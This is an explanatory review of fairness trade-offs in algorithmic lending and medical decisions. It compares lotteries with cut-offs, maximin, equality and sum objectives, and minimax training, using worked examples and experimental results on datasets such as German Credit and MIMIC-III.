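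Tied scores are a separate reason to randomise. The lottery in the loan example helps only because all 80 strong applicants score exactly 0.9. If their scores were spread evenly between 0.85 and 0.95 in both groups, a shared cut-off that admitted the top 6 per cent of them would remove the gap and earn the bank about 4.0 instead of 3.6. Ties also matter when the groups have separate rules, because no combination of rules makes the two groups equal without a draw among A's strong applicants. The proof by Wilms and Heitz initially allows for such a draw by dividing the scores into narrow bins and letting the bank accept only some of the people in the bin that contains the threshold. This lottery disappears as the width of the bins shrinks to zero, but the number of people tied at a single score stays the same.

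Agarwal and Deshpande (2022), in *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation*, showed that the most accurate rule satisfying a parity criterion exactly needs to randomise only among people with the same score, and at no more than one score in each group. In their example, everyone in the advantaged group has a score of 0.75, while half of the disadvantaged group scores 0.5 and the other half 0. The only deterministic rules with equal acceptance rates accept everybody or nobody, and both are wrong half the time. Accepting the half of the disadvantaged group that scores 0.5, and half of the advantaged group chosen at random, cuts the error rate to 37.5 per cent.

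In their experiments, Gupta and colleagues tried 100 cut-offs, about 0.01 apart, and combined each with ten degrees of randomness, so the randomised class had ten times as many rules per group from which to find a small gap. Real datasets also contain a limited number of people, so moving a cut-off switches whole individuals from refusal to acceptance, while a randomised rule can change their chances smoothly. On German Credit, their network classified 98 per cent of the training cases correctly but only 72 per cent of the test cases. It had probably pushed many training scores close to 0 or 1, where cut-offs 0.01 apart cannot separate them.

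Both of their classes also exclude upper-bound rules, which a lottery can partly replace. In the medical example of Wilms and Heitz, the hospital's utility at a gap of zero was 0.13 with lower bounds only and 0.21 with an upper bound in group 1. By the same calculation, treating 29 per cent of group 1 at random gives about 0.15. Comparing the lottery only with lower-bound rules would therefore make randomising look like an improvement, even though a deterministic rule with an upper bound does better.

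On German Credit and Home Credit, the lender's profit depends on loan size, so two applicants with the same score can be worth different amounts to the lender. The deterministic theorem does not cover this case. A deterministic rule that took loan size into account might beat both a cut-off and a lottery based on the score alone.

Finally, the randomised policies in the experiments are not free mixtures. Each gives an applicant with score p a chance of acceptance of

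1 / (1 + e^(−β(p − γ))),

an S-shaped curve that equals one half at p = γ and becomes steeper as β grows, until it is practically a cut-off. Using such a curve amounts to drawing a random cut-off for each applicant from a bell-shaped distribution around γ. Every S-curve is therefore a mixture of cut-offs, but most mixtures are not S-curves. With two groups and the equality objective, the best mixture of shared lower-bound rules never needs more than two cut-offs, which gives a staircase: refusal at the bottom, one fixed chance in the middle and acceptance at the top. An S-curve can only approximate this, though sometimes very closely. In the loan example, β = 30 and γ = 0.99, both of which were on the tested grid, give the strong applicants a 6.3 per cent chance and everyone else practically none.

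### Is it fair to decide by lot?

A bank with a cut-off of 0.667 makes opposite decisions about applicants who score 0.66 and 0.67, although its model is barely precise enough to separate them. Boyle (1997), in *Organizations selecting people*, argued that a fair selection process should treat candidates as equals when they are not measurably different, and that lotteries can help. Saunders (2008), in *The equality of lotteries*, explains that a lottery is fair because it gives equal chances to people with equal claims to a good that not everyone can have. Saunders adds that people may have reason to prefer a constructed lottery to a "natural" one that might be biased. The fourth decimal place of a credit score looks like a natural lottery of this kind, because its noise may not affect all groups equally.

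Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, extend the argument to people whose claims are unequal. They rely on the philosopher John Broome, for whom a claim is something a person is owed as a matter of fairness, and is still owed when somebody else's claim is slightly stronger. If two patients need the same kidney and their chances of survival are 51 and 49 per cent, always choosing the first gives the second nothing, while a lottery at least gives the second a "surrogate satisfaction". Broome therefore wants chances to rise with the strength of the claim, and no claim to be overridden completely. An S-curve meets both conditions if the score measures the claim, whereas a cut-off meets neither.

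The philosopher Brad Hooker objected that a weighted lottery becomes very unfair when claims are far apart. If the patients' chances were 99 and 1 per cent, a win for the second would be hard to defend. Jain and colleagues respond by limiting the lottery to people near the cut-off. In one version, the strongest candidates get half the places outright. A weighted lottery among the next strongest fills the other half, with as many entrants as there are places in total. In simulations, this reduced the success rate among those selected by less than 5 percentage points. A similar lottery lowered the rate by 0.8 per cent on Swiss data about unemployed people, where the aim was to find those who would stay out of work for at least a year.

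Randomising helps more when several organisations choose among the same people. More than 60 per cent of Fortune 100 companies use the same vendor for automated hiring, so someone its model underrates may be rejected everywhere. In one simulation with more than two decision makers, a lottery that lowered each one's expected utility by about 2 per cent reduced the share of people they all rejected by over 20 per cent.

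How much to randomise depends on how good a reason the score gives for choosing one person over another. *Three Arguments for Lotteries* (Stone, 2010) finds that the usual arguments for lotteries all appeal to a single "sanitizing effect": a lottery keeps bad reasons out of a decision. As the review of Stone's *The Luck of the Draw* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out, a lottery also keeps out good reasons, so it is appropriate only when the bad reasons outweigh the good ones. The difference between scores of 0.66 and 0.67 is barely a reason at all, but the difference between 0.4 and 0.9 is a good one if the model is sound.

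Philosophers also disagree about whether a lottery's value can come from its consequences. Broome (1984), in *Selecting people randomly*, thinks a utilitarian account of random selection is inadequate, while Peterson, in *The moral importance of selecting people randomly*, defends a lottery for pandemic vaccine on purely consequentialist grounds. The sum objective as written cannot explain the value of a lottery, because under it a mixture is never better than the best option in it. Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, holds that when one can save either five people or one, tossing a coin is the only fair procedure, but one should still save the five because the greater good overrides fairness.

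The lotteries that close gaps between groups fit this moral case poorly, because the argument from claims assumes a scarce good. In the loan example, the bank could lend to all 80 strong applicants at a profit, and it refuses most of them only to shrink the gap. Stone (2009), in *Lotteries, Justice and Probability*, names efficient outcomes as one of three conditions for a theory of justice that supports fair lotteries, and it is hard to see how withholding loans that benefit both sides could meet that condition. Broome's idea of fairness would not rule this out. In a passage quoted in *Treating Broome Fairly*, he writes that fairness is perfect when people with equal claims all get the same amount, even if they get nothing. On this view, the duty to satisfy claims does not come from fairness, so a lottery that levels down can be fair and still wrong.

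Jain and colleagues themselves reject lotteries in criminal justice, because a court should judge each defendant on the evidence and not in comparison with others. A lender with enough money for every good applicant is arguably more like that court than like a hospital with one kidney for several patients, because the lender can also judge each applicant separately.

The range of scores the lottery covers also matters. The third bank's best lottery refuses about half of all applicants with scores above 0.235, including those almost certain to repay, so it does far more than break ties at the margin. S-curves also randomise decisions across a wide range of scores, and not everyone benefits from a loan. With β = 5 and γ = 0.667, an applicant with a score of 0.2 has a 9 per cent chance of a loan that would probably harm them, while one with a score of 0.95 has a one-in-five chance of refusal.

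Gupta and colleagues suggest randomising only for people whose outcomes are most uncertain, and they ask for clear communication, audits and a justification wherever an organisation does so. A lender would also have to record each draw. Agarwal and Deshpande note that a randomised rule can give the same person different decisions on different occasions. An applicant with a 6.4 per cent chance each time who could keep reapplying would have a better than even chance of getting a loan within eleven attempts.

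## How far apart are the fronts in experiments?

Gupta and colleagues computed fronts for the equality and maximin objectives on five datasets. They generated two, one about loans and one about hiring. The other three contain real records: the 1,000 loan applications in German Credit, about 99,000 from the lender Home Credit, and 4,559 intensive-care patients with sepsis from the hospital database MIMIC-III. For the patients, the decision is whether to use a ventilator, and the good outcome is survival.

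Each dataset has a utility matrix for the decision maker and another for the decision subjects. The table shows the gains and losses these matrices imply, relative to a refusal.

| Dataset | Decision maker's gain if the outcome is good | Loss if it is bad | Decision maker's cut-off | Subjects' cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic credit | 28.5 | 0.44 | 0.015 | 0.31 |
| Synthetic hiring | 50 | 2.5 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
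| German Credit | interest over the loan's term | 1% of the loan | 0.09 for one year at 10% interest | 0.31 |
| Home Credit | 15 years of payments minus the loan | 0.1% of the loan | below 0.01 if the gain exceeds a tenth of the loan | 0.31 |
| MIMIC-III sepsis | 120 | 20 | 0.14 | none |

The loss entries have a minus sign in only some of the published matrices. The accompanying text describes them as losses, and the cut-offs in the table are based on that description.

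In these experiments, every decision maker is more lenient than is good for its subjects, so the conflict is over people whom acceptance would probably harm. In the loan example, by contrast, the bank was stricter than its applicants would have liked.

In the hospital case, a patient who survives gets 100 with or without a ventilator, while one who dies gets −40 with it and −20 without. The matrix therefore implies that ventilation never benefits anyone. The model assumes that the decision cannot change whether a patient survives. That assumption is reasonable for a loan applicant's ability to repay, but much less so for a treatment meant to keep people alive.

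Gupta and colleagues call their numbers illustrative and chose some of them to produce a meaningful trade-off. The experiments can show how fronts behave under given utilities, but not how often real lenders or hospitals face such trade-offs.

For the synthetic datasets, they used the true probabilities as scores. For the real ones, they trained a neural network on part of the data and then left it unchanged. They tried every policy in their grid of cut-offs and S-curves, kept those that were Pareto-optimal on the training data, and applied them to the test data. A policy that was optimal on the training data may not be optimal for new people, so they recomputed the front from the test results.

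### Measuring a front by its area

Gupta and colleagues compare whole fronts using hypervolume, a standard measure that is an area when there are two objectives. It is measured from a reference point slightly worse than the worst values on any of the fronts being compared. Each policy on a front dominates the rectangle between itself and that point, and the hypervolume is the total area these rectangles cover, counting overlaps once.

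The normalised version divides this by the area of the rectangle between the reference point and the "utopia point", which combines the best value of each objective. A score of 1 means that a single policy achieves the best of both, so the objectives do not conflict. A score near 0 means that any policy good at one objective is bad at the other.

These scores can compare classes of policy on the same dataset under the same principle, because the rectangle is the same. They cannot show which principle reduces profit more, because normalising removes that difference. In the loan example with group-specific rules, both fronts are straight lines, so each covers half of its rectangle and scores about 0.5. But the bank gives up 26 units of profit to reach the end of the equality front and 64 to reach the end of the maximin front.

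### What randomising added

The table gives the normalised scores on the training data, first with cut-offs only and then with randomised rules as well.

| Dataset | Equality, shared rules | Equality, group-specific rules | Maximin, shared rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic credit | 0.26 → 0.47 | 0.82 → 0.87 | 0.82 → 0.83 |
| Synthetic hiring | 0.24 → 0.47 | 0.87 → 0.90 | 0.81 → 0.81 |
| German Credit | 0.18 → 0.35 | 0.82 → 0.91 | 0.76 → 0.77 |
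| Home Credit | 0.02 → 0.31 | 0.97 → 0.98 | 0.99 → 0.99 |
| MIMIC-III sepsis | 0.97 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.89 → 0.89 |

Under the equality objective with shared rules, randomising roughly doubled the score on three datasets and raised it from almost zero on Home Credit. Randomising barely mattered under maximin, where the best rules were almost deterministic and highly random rules did worse.

Separate cut-offs for each group helped far more than lotteries did. Without any randomness, they raised the equality score from 0.26 to 0.82 on the synthetic credit data and from 0.02 to 0.97 on the Home Credit data. Lotteries are mainly useful to an organisation that is not allowed to use group membership, and even there they recover only part of what separate cut-offs would achieve.

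The gains on the synthetic datasets and Home Credit held up on the test data. On German Credit, the gain with shared rules almost disappeared, with scores of 0.29 for cut-offs and 0.31 for randomised rules. A second measure, the area between the two fronts at equal profit, fell from 0.12 in training to zero. But with group-specific rules, the gain on the same dataset grew from 0.63 to 0.96. These large shifts in opposite directions suggest that 1,000 applications are too few for firm conclusions. The scores also have no error bars.

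On German Credit, the normalised score for deterministic shared rules rose from 0.18 in training to 0.29 on the test data. The raw area fell from 421 to 285, but the rectangle shrank proportionally more, so the higher score does not mean that the policies did better on new applicants. For the sepsis patients, the shared deterministic equality front collapsed to a single point on the test data, and its score fell from 0.97 to 0.16.

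### How much is at stake under each principle

The raw areas, unlike the normalised scores, allow a rough comparison between the principles. The gap and the minimum are both in the subjects' units, so the two rectangles for a dataset also have the same units. Dividing each raw area by its normalised score gives the area of the rectangle.

| Dataset | Rectangle under equality | Rectangle under maximin | Ratio |
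|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic credit | 24 | 0.22 | 110 |
| Synthetic hiring | 36 | 0.28 | 130 |
| German Credit | 2,300 | 62 | 37 |
| Home Credit | 18 million | 12,500 | 1,500 |
| MIMIC-III sepsis | 3.9 | 2.1 | 1.8 |

In the four lending and hiring datasets, the range of trade-offs is much smaller under maximin than under equality. The decision maker's own best policy already accepts nearly everyone. To help the worst-off group as much as possible, the decision maker only has to refuse the people in that group whom acceptance would harm, and it earns little from them. Closing the gap between the groups can require much larger changes to how it treats the better-off group.

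On the German Credit data, a bank using group-specific rules kept about 98 per cent of its maximum utility when it came close to the best possible minimum, but less than 75 per cent when it removed the gap completely.

The second figure may overstate how much profit the bank loses under equality, because the grid had no upper-bound rules. In Wilms and Heitz's medical example, where the decision maker is also more lenient than its subjects would like, such a rule let the hospital keep about two-thirds of its maximum, instead of about two-fifths, at a gap of zero. Adding upper-bound rules on German Credit might preserve more of the bank's profit, but the bank would have to refuse the better-off group's strongest applicants.

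### The same dataset with a different bank

Hertweck and colleagues had earlier studied maximin on German Credit, with the same matrix for applicants, and found that the bank lost money at most points on the front. They predicted repayment with a logistic regression and tried 101 thresholds for women and 101 for men, each as both a lower and an upper bound, for a total of 40,804 combinations. The fairness score was the lower of the two groups' average utilities, counting only people who would repay.

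At the bank's most profitable policy, women who would repay had lower utility than men who would. Along the front, the worse-off group's utility rose steadily until everyone who would repay got a loan and both groups reached the maximum utility of 10. The gap between women and men did not shrink steadily, because reducing it is not part of the maximin objective.

Many policies on the front lost the bank money, but a few near its profitable end earned a profit and still gave both groups high utilities. Raising the bank's profit slightly from there would have made the policies much less fair. The losses came from raising the lower of the two groups' utilities as far as possible.

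Still, the same principle on the same dataset keeps 98 per cent of the maximum in one case and loses money on most of the front in the other. Much of the difference comes from how much a default costs.

| | Hertweck and colleagues | Gupta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Bank's loss on a default | the whole loan | 1% of the loan |
| Bank's cut-off at 10% interest for one year | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Whose utility counts | people who would repay | all applicants |
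| What the best minimum requires | loans to everyone who would repay | no loans to people below 0.31 in the worse-off group |

If a bank loses the whole loan when a borrower defaults, it needs the interest from ten repaid loans of the same size to cover the loss. It therefore refuses most of the people a loan would help, and each step towards maximin means lending to some of them at a loss. If the bank loses only 1 per cent of the loan, it lends to almost everyone even before any step towards maximin.

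A fairness score that counts only people who would repay adds to the cost, because it leaves out the harm of default. The score keeps rising as the bank lends to riskier people, even those whose probability of repaying is below 0.3125 and who can expect to be worse off with a loan. The bank cannot tell in advance who will repay, so it has to lend to nearly everyone to reach all those who would. Suppose seven in ten applicants repay loans of equal size after one year, with 10 per cent interest. If the bank lends to all the applicants and a default costs it the whole loan, it loses 23 per cent of the money it lends. If a default costs it 1 per cent of the loan, it earns 6.7 per cent.

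In the two-group loan example, we can change only the bank's matrix and keep the 200 applicants, their scores and their utilities the same, with all applicants counted.

| Bank's gain and loss | Bank's own best profit | Profit at the best minimum | Profit at zero gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 10 | 0 | −453 | −0.3 |
| 1 and 2 | 56 | −8 | 29.8 |
| 1 and 0.1 | 116.4 | 116.4 | 82.3 |

Neither equality nor maximin is cheaper for the bank in general. The top row uses the ratio that Hertweck and colleagues assumed, and the bottom row uses the ratio that Gupta and colleagues' matrix gives for a one-year loan at 10 per cent. The first bank refuses all 200 people, because even a score of 0.9 is below its cut-off. Equality costs it almost nothing, since nearly everyone is equally without a loan, but maximin is ruinous. The last bank lends to everyone, which is already the best policy for the worst-off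 group, so maximin costs it nothing, while complete equality costs 29 per cent of the profit.

Real lenders probably fall between these extremes, since they often recover part of a loan after a default but rarely 99 per cent of it. An intermediate matrix would be more informative than either study's. The code published by Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues lets users change the fairness criterion, so anyone could compute the equality front on the same scores.

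The applicants' matrix also matters, though the one variation Gupta and colleagues report made little difference. On German Credit, they gave women a higher benefit than men from a repaid loan. With the equality objective, randomising raised the score from 0.47 to 0.52 under shared rules and from 0.92 to 0.97 under group-specific rules, much the same pattern as before.

### Varying asymmetry and alignment

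Gupta and colleagues also varied the matrices on synthetic credit data to test their claims about when lotteries help. They changed the ratio of the lender's gain to its loss for each of two applicant matrices, one aligned with the lender's interests and one misaligned, according to the α measure from their theory.

Under the equality objective, lotteries helped more as the ratio rose above 1, and the gains were nearly the same for the aligned and misaligned applicant matrices. Under maximin, the gains were negligible for the aligned matrix except at extreme ratios, but rose sharply for the misaligned one. Lotteries helped shared rules more than group-specific rules throughout.

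The main experiments could not have shown the maximin effect, because α is positive for all five datasets. This includes the sepsis dataset, even though its matrix makes ventilation bad for every patient and the hospital wants to ventilate anyone whose chance of survival is above 0.14. The small maximin gains in these experiments therefore fit the theory, but do not show that lotteries are generally useless under maximin.

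The finding that alignment makes no difference under equality may partly be a result of arithmetic. Reversing the sign of every entry in the applicants' matrix turns an aligned matrix into a misaligned one but doesn't change the size of any gap. If the two matrices in the ablation were close to negatives of each other, the equality results had to be nearly identical.

### All three objectives in one simulated economy

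The experiments on German Credit leave out the sum objective and treat each decision as a single event. *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) trained lending policies for all three objectives in a simulator where loans affect who applies later. The simulated population has 12,000 men and 12,000 women, with starting wealth based on US census data. The men start about $13,000 richer on average, but default risks have the same spread in both groups.

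A borrower who repays gains wealth equal to 17 per cent of the loan. Default and refusal leave a person's wealth unchanged, so a loan never harms the borrower. The lender earns 18 per cent interest or loses the whole loan, so its cut-off is a repayment probability of about 0.85. Members of a group apply more often when the group is richer than average or has recently received more loans, so a group's early lead tends to grow.

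The learning algorithm maximised profit plus a weighted fairness term based on the groups' average wealth. It raised the weight while the fairness term missed a preset target and lowered it once the term met the target. The table shows averages over ten runs.

| Objective | Lender's profit (millions, simulator's units) | Final wealth gap (thousands of dollars) | Loans per man | Loans per woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
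| Equality | 1.30 | 72 | 243 | 227 |
| Maximin | 1.27 | 3,082 | 80 | 790 |
| Sum | 4.72 | 1,956 | 71 | 512 |

A lender that considered only profit earned 7.50 million and left a gap of 1,181. The equality objective nearly closed the gap, but the lender earned only 17 per cent as much profit.

The other two objectives, maximin and sum, did not produce the best results by their own measures. Wealth grows only through repaid loans, so the loan counts show roughly how each group fared. The worse-off group received 80 loans per person under maximin and 227 under equality. Total wealth grew more under maximin than under sum. These policies are evidently far from the true maximin and sum optima, so the table does not measure the trade-offs between the principles.

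The targets explain part of this, because the algorithm had to make the poorer group's wealth grow by a set amount in each period rather than by as much as possible. Feedback in the simulator explains the rest. Women were poorer at the start, so the maximin policy favoured them. They overtook the men and then applied much more often, and the policy never restored the balance.

Palit and colleagues recommend the equality objective and report that it closes the wealth gap while keeping two-thirds of the maximum profit. That profit, 4.91 million, comes from a separate version with a fixed fairness weight chosen to balance profit and equality. The maximin and sum results reported beside it come from the standard procedure, under which the equality objective earned 1.30 million. A well-chosen fixed weight might have improved the maximin and sum results too.

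The ranking also changed when the fairness term compared approval rates among creditworthy applicants instead of wealth. All three objectives then kept about 90 per cent or more of the maximum profit. Maximin left an average wealth gap of 208 and the sum 535, though the runs varied so much that men ended up wealthier in some and women in others. The equality objective left a gap of 1,087, almost as large as with no fairness term at all. It equalised approval rates early on, but then its weight fell to nearly zero and the lender in effect maximised profit. Equal approval rates also did not correct the difference in applications, of which men filed about four times as many as women over the whole run.

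## How are the objectives optimised on real data?

Most of the experiments so far trained a model first and then searched for good policies among its scores. Palit and colleagues' simulation instead included the fairness term in training. Both approaches are common. A survey cited in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) counted nearly 400 methods for making models fairer, of which 212 change how a model learns, 56 adjust its outputs afterwards and 123 alter the data beforehand.

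### Choosing the policy after training

Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data*, give each person two predicted scores, one for the profit from accepting them and one for the change in their welfare. For a weight α between 0 and 1, the decision maker accepts everyone for whom

(1 − α) × profit score + α × welfare score ≥ 0.

Varying α from 0 to 1 traces the front without retraining. In the loan example, this gives the threshold rule derived earlier, with w = α/(1 − α).

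An error in a score lowers weighted utility only if it changes the decision, and the loss is then no larger than the error. The average loss is therefore at most (1 − α) times the average error in the profit score plus α times the average error in the welfare score. Suppose the bank's estimates of the repayment probability p are off by 0.05 on average. The profit score, 3p − 2, is then off by 0.15 on average and the welfare score, 16p − 5, by 0.8, so at α = 1/11 the average loss is at most 0.21 per applicant.

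Rolf and colleagues applied the method to about 40,000 videos that YouTube had recommended, with user engagement as the profit and a measure of each video's quality as the welfare. Average quality could rise substantially with an almost negligible loss of engagement.

Their welfare measure is a sum over individuals, so this front is for the sum objective. Maximin and equality would require group-specific rules. According to *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025), lawyers commonly read the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act as forbidding separate models for different groups. A designer bound by that reading can still use group labels during training to find one model that serves all groups tolerably well.

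### Minimax training as a game

Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, proposed training a classifier to minimise its highest group loss. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, then framed this as a game between a learner, who fits models, and a regulator, who sets a weight λ for each group.

1. The regulator starts with weights equal to the groups' shares of the data.
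2. The learner fits the model with the lowest weighted loss, Σ λ_g × L_g, where L_g is the average loss in group g.
3. The regulator multiplies each group's weight by exp(η × L_g), where η is a step size, so the groups with the highest losses gain the most weight.
4. The players repeat steps 2 and 3 for T rounds. The final model is a lottery that gives each of the T fitted models the same chance.

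Suppose group A contains 80 per cent of the people and group B the other 20 per cent, and the learner has only two models to choose from.

| Model | Error in A | Error in B | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 30% | 14% |
| Second | 25% | 15% | 23% |
| Lottery with a one-in-three chance of the first | 20% | 20% | 20% |

With a step size of 1, the learner picks the first model for seven rounds, while B's weight grows from a quarter of A's to slightly more than A's. It then switches to the second model, and the game settles into a cycle with one round of the first model for every two of the second. In the long run this produces the lottery in the last row, which has the lowest possible maximum group error. If a third group had an error of 5 per cent under both models, minimax training would leave that error unchanged, while exact equality would require raising it to 20 per cent.

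Diana and colleagues prove that with K groups, ln(K)/(2ε²) rounds bring the highest group loss within ε of the lowest possible value. For four groups and a tolerance of 0.05, that is about 280 rounds, each requiring a new model fit. A hundred groups would need about 920. The proof assumes that the learner always finds the model with the lowest weighted loss. This is realistic for linear regression. For classification, there is no efficient general method for minimising the number of errors, so in practice the learner minimises a smoother loss.

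A second algorithm traces the whole trade-off curve between overall loss and the highest group loss. It minimises overall loss while keeping every group's loss below a limit that the designer varies. Its guarantee is much weaker, with a worst-case bound of about 17 million rounds for the same four groups and tolerance.

The algorithm of Martinez and colleagues also reweights groups, but returns a single model instead of a lottery. They tested it on intensive-care records from MIMIC-III, predicting which patients would die, with eight groups defined by age, ethnicity and whether the patient died. An ordinary neural network was right about 89.5 per cent of patients overall but only 19.0 per cent in its worst group. Minimax training raised accuracy in the worst group to 72.6 per cent but lowered overall accuracy to 76.2 per cent. Simply sampling all groups equally often achieved most of that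 gain, raising the worst group to 66.8 per cent. Because the groups were defined partly by whether patients died, much of the improvement probably came from predicting more deaths. On German Credit, accuracy for women rose from 70.7 to 72.5 per cent, but it varied by more than 5 points between splits of the data.

### Why equality is harder to train for

Training for equality, unlike minimax training, can require a negative weight on a group with a low loss, as it did for the thresholds on the Pareto front. A negative weight rewards the model for making mistakes about that group. It can also make the training problem non-convex, so the learner may no longer find the best model reliably.

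Diana and colleagues compared the two objectives on COMPAS, a set of arrest records from Broward County, Florida, that researchers use to predict reoffending within two years. They used the same kind of model for both, which can handle negative weights. The highest group error was about 32.5 per cent under minimax training. Every group did worse under the equal-error method, with errors of 38 to 39 per cent. They measured these errors on the training data, as they did the others they report for their smaller datasets.

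### What 2025 and 2026 added

*Scalable Min-Max Optimization via Primal-Dual Exact Pareto Optimization* (2025) looks for a model whose losses are all equal, after applying any weights the designer has set, and that no other model beats on every loss at once. Such a model must be minimax-optimal, because any model with a lower maximum loss would beat it on every loss. But the condition permits levelling down. In the example with three groups, a model with an error of 20 per cent in all three would satisfy it, even though the third group could have had 5 per cent.

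Other recent work addresses sequences of decisions with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy by trial and error from the rewards its actions bring. Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, treat each user's reward as a separate objective and combine the rewards with the generalised Gini formula, which gives the worst-off user the most weight. They train a single network that takes the weights as an input, so a designer can move to another point on the front without retraining. Earlier methods mostly learned one policy for one fixed set of weights.

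A policy can also be fairer if it randomises or keeps track of what each user has received so far. For instance, a lender that can make only one loan a month could alternate between two groups instead of drawing lots. In three test domains, the new methods produced fairer results than existing multi-objective methods.

Siddique and colleagues search only among policies that maximise some weighted sum of the rewards, and prove that these include the fair policies. This can be true in general only if policies can be mixed. If the only options give two users rewards of (10, 0), (0, 10) or (4, 4), a Gini formula with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 selects (4, 4). A weighted sum with weights adding up to 1 never selects (4, 4), because that option scores 4 and one of the others always scores at least 5.

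### One formula from the mean to the worst case

A designer who wants neither extreme can use Rigobon's family of objectives, in which a parameter k sets the balance between the mean loss and the highest loss:

L(k) = (1/k) × log( (1/n) × Σ exp(k × lossᵢ) ).

When k is close to zero, exp(k × loss) is approximately 1 + k × loss, so L(k) is approximately the mean. When k is large, the highest loss dominates the sum. The table compares two models, listing three people's losses for each.

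| k | Losses of 1, 2 and 6 | Losses of 4, 4 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.02 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 3.24 | 4 |
| 1 | 4.93 | 4 |
| 10 | 5.89 | 4 |
| 100 | 5.99 | 4 |

For the first model, L(k) rises from the mean of 3 to the maximum of 6 as k increases. A designer prefers the first model when k is below about 0.41 and the second when k is above that. Rigobon conjectures that the limit at very large k breaks ties as leximin does.

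During training, each person's influence on the model is proportional to exp(k × loss). At k = 0.1, the person with a loss of 6 has 44 per cent of the influence, and at k = 1 they have 98 per cent. The regulator in the minimax game also uses exponential weights, but its weights accumulate over the rounds, while these depend only on the current losses.

The parameter k can also be read as a degree of risk aversion. Imagine someone who will be assigned one of the three losses at random and does not yet know which, a weaker version of Rawls's veil of ignorance. If exp(k × loss) measures how bad a loss is for them, L(k) is the certain loss they would consider as bad as the gamble. With k = 1, they would accept a certain loss of up to 4.93 to avoid equal chances of losing 1, 2 or 6, although the gamble's average loss is only 3. Rigobon suggests a low k for decisions with small consequences and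 a high k for matters such as credit and criminal justice. However, the meaning of k depends on the units of loss. Measuring the same losses in units a tenth as large makes their values ten times as big, so k must be divided by ten to keep the same ranking.

Higher values of k also slow training down. Under standard assumptions about the loss function, each step of gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the model in the direction that reduces the objective fastest, multiplies the remaining distance to the best value by at most

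1 − C_min / (C_max + 2Ck).

Here C_min and C_max bound the curvature of the loss, and C bounds its squared slope. If all three are 1, the maximum number of steps needed to remove 99 per cent of the distance rises from 12 at k = 1 to about 920 at k = 100. Rigobon reduced the computing time considerably by starting the search at each k from the solution for a slightly lower k.

### Results on five datasets

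Rigobon trained logistic regressions on five datasets over a range of k and recorded the average and highest individual losses. Raising k moves the objective towards maximin, and its effect depended on the data. The trade-off was clearest on COMPAS and the US crime dataset Communities and Crime, where the highest loss fell and the average loss rose as k increased. On Bank Marketing and Adult Income, a higher k reduced the highest loss only slightly, and on Credit Card Default the model hardly changed.

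The results for racial groups on COMPAS are less encouraging. A higher k made the groups more equal, but the average group loss and the highest group loss both rose, which suggests that the groups became more equal by all becoming worse off. This was possible because the objective protects the individual with the highest loss, not the worst-off group. The use of squared error may explain the result. A model that gives everybody a score of 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25 for every person, whatever their outcome. Its worst case is much better than that of a model that is sometimes confidently wrong, and it treats all groups equally, but it is useless for making decisions. A strong emphasis on the worst-off individual can push a model towards such uniform scores.

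Neural networks with one to four layers hardly changed the average individual loss on COMPAS but could reduce the highest loss considerably. Rigobon measured all these losses on the training data, though, so the networks may partly have memorised the difficult cases.

### Why a minimum is harder to estimate than a mean

A designer works with estimates of group utility, and estimates for small groups are noisy. Suppose a bank has records of 900 borrowers from group A and 25 from group B, and the true repayment rate is 70 per cent in both. Under the loan matrix, borrowers' true average utility is 5.5 in each group. A single borrower's utility has a standard deviation of 6.9, so the estimated average is typically off by 0.23 for A and by 1.4 for B. The average over all 925 borrowers is also off by only about 0.23, because B has little influence on it. But if B appears worse off, the estimated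 minimum group utility depends entirely on B's 25 borrowers.

Taking the lowest of several estimates also introduces a downward bias. Suppose two groups both have a true utility of 5, and each estimate is independent and equally likely to be 4 or 6. The estimated mean is correct on average, but the estimated minimum is 4 three times out of four and 6 otherwise, so it averages 4.5. With four such groups, it averages 4.125. The group that looks worst off may only have had an unlucky sample, and a maximin planner would then sacrifice other groups' utility to help it.

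Searching for the best policy introduces a bias in the other direction. The policy with the highest estimated minimum usually scored that high partly by chance, so its minimum tends to be lower on new data.

Diana and colleagues prove that the difference between training and true error in a group shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the group's size. The uncertainty in the highest group error is therefore limited by the smallest group. Halving it takes about four times as much data from that group, and more data from the others does not help. In a test on internet traffic, the highest group error was 0.22 per cent on the training data and 0.29 per cent on new data. The difference is small, but a different group had the highest error on the new data.

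Limited data also affects how losses are distributed between groups. Fallah and colleagues study a planner who fits one linear model for two groups by minimising a weighted sum of their errors. For example, suppose the best coefficient is 0 for group A and 2 for group B, and each group's loss is the squared distance from its own best value. With equal weights, the planner aims for 1, which gives both groups a loss of 1. If sampling error moves the estimate to 1.1, A's loss rises by 21 per cent to 1.21 and B's falls to 0.81, but the mean loss rises by only 1 per cent.

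In large samples, the increase in the weighted loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but the shift between groups shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. A hundred times more data reduces the first by a factor of 100 and the second by a factor of 10. The simple case shows why maximin is more sensitive to estimation error, although Fallah and colleagues do not study maximin. A minimax planner would also aim for a coefficient of 1, and an error of 0.1 in either direction would raise the highest loss to 1.21.

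Their results also address how many people to sample from each group. If the planner already knows how the applicants' characteristics are distributed in each group, for instance from application files, the planner does best by collecting more outcomes from the group that has more weight, noisier outcomes or more varied characteristics. Having to learn those distributions from the same sample adds a second source of error, which grows with the difference between the groups' best models. For very different groups, the best plan moves towards equal sample sizes, even if the planner gives one group more weight. Even with equal samples, the same error in the shared model can harm one group more than the other.

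Fallah and colleagues also bound the error for all possible weights at once, so a planner can look at the whole estimated front before choosing a point. The bound limits how far each fitted model is from the target for its own weights, but it does not show that a minimax algorithm has found the right weights.

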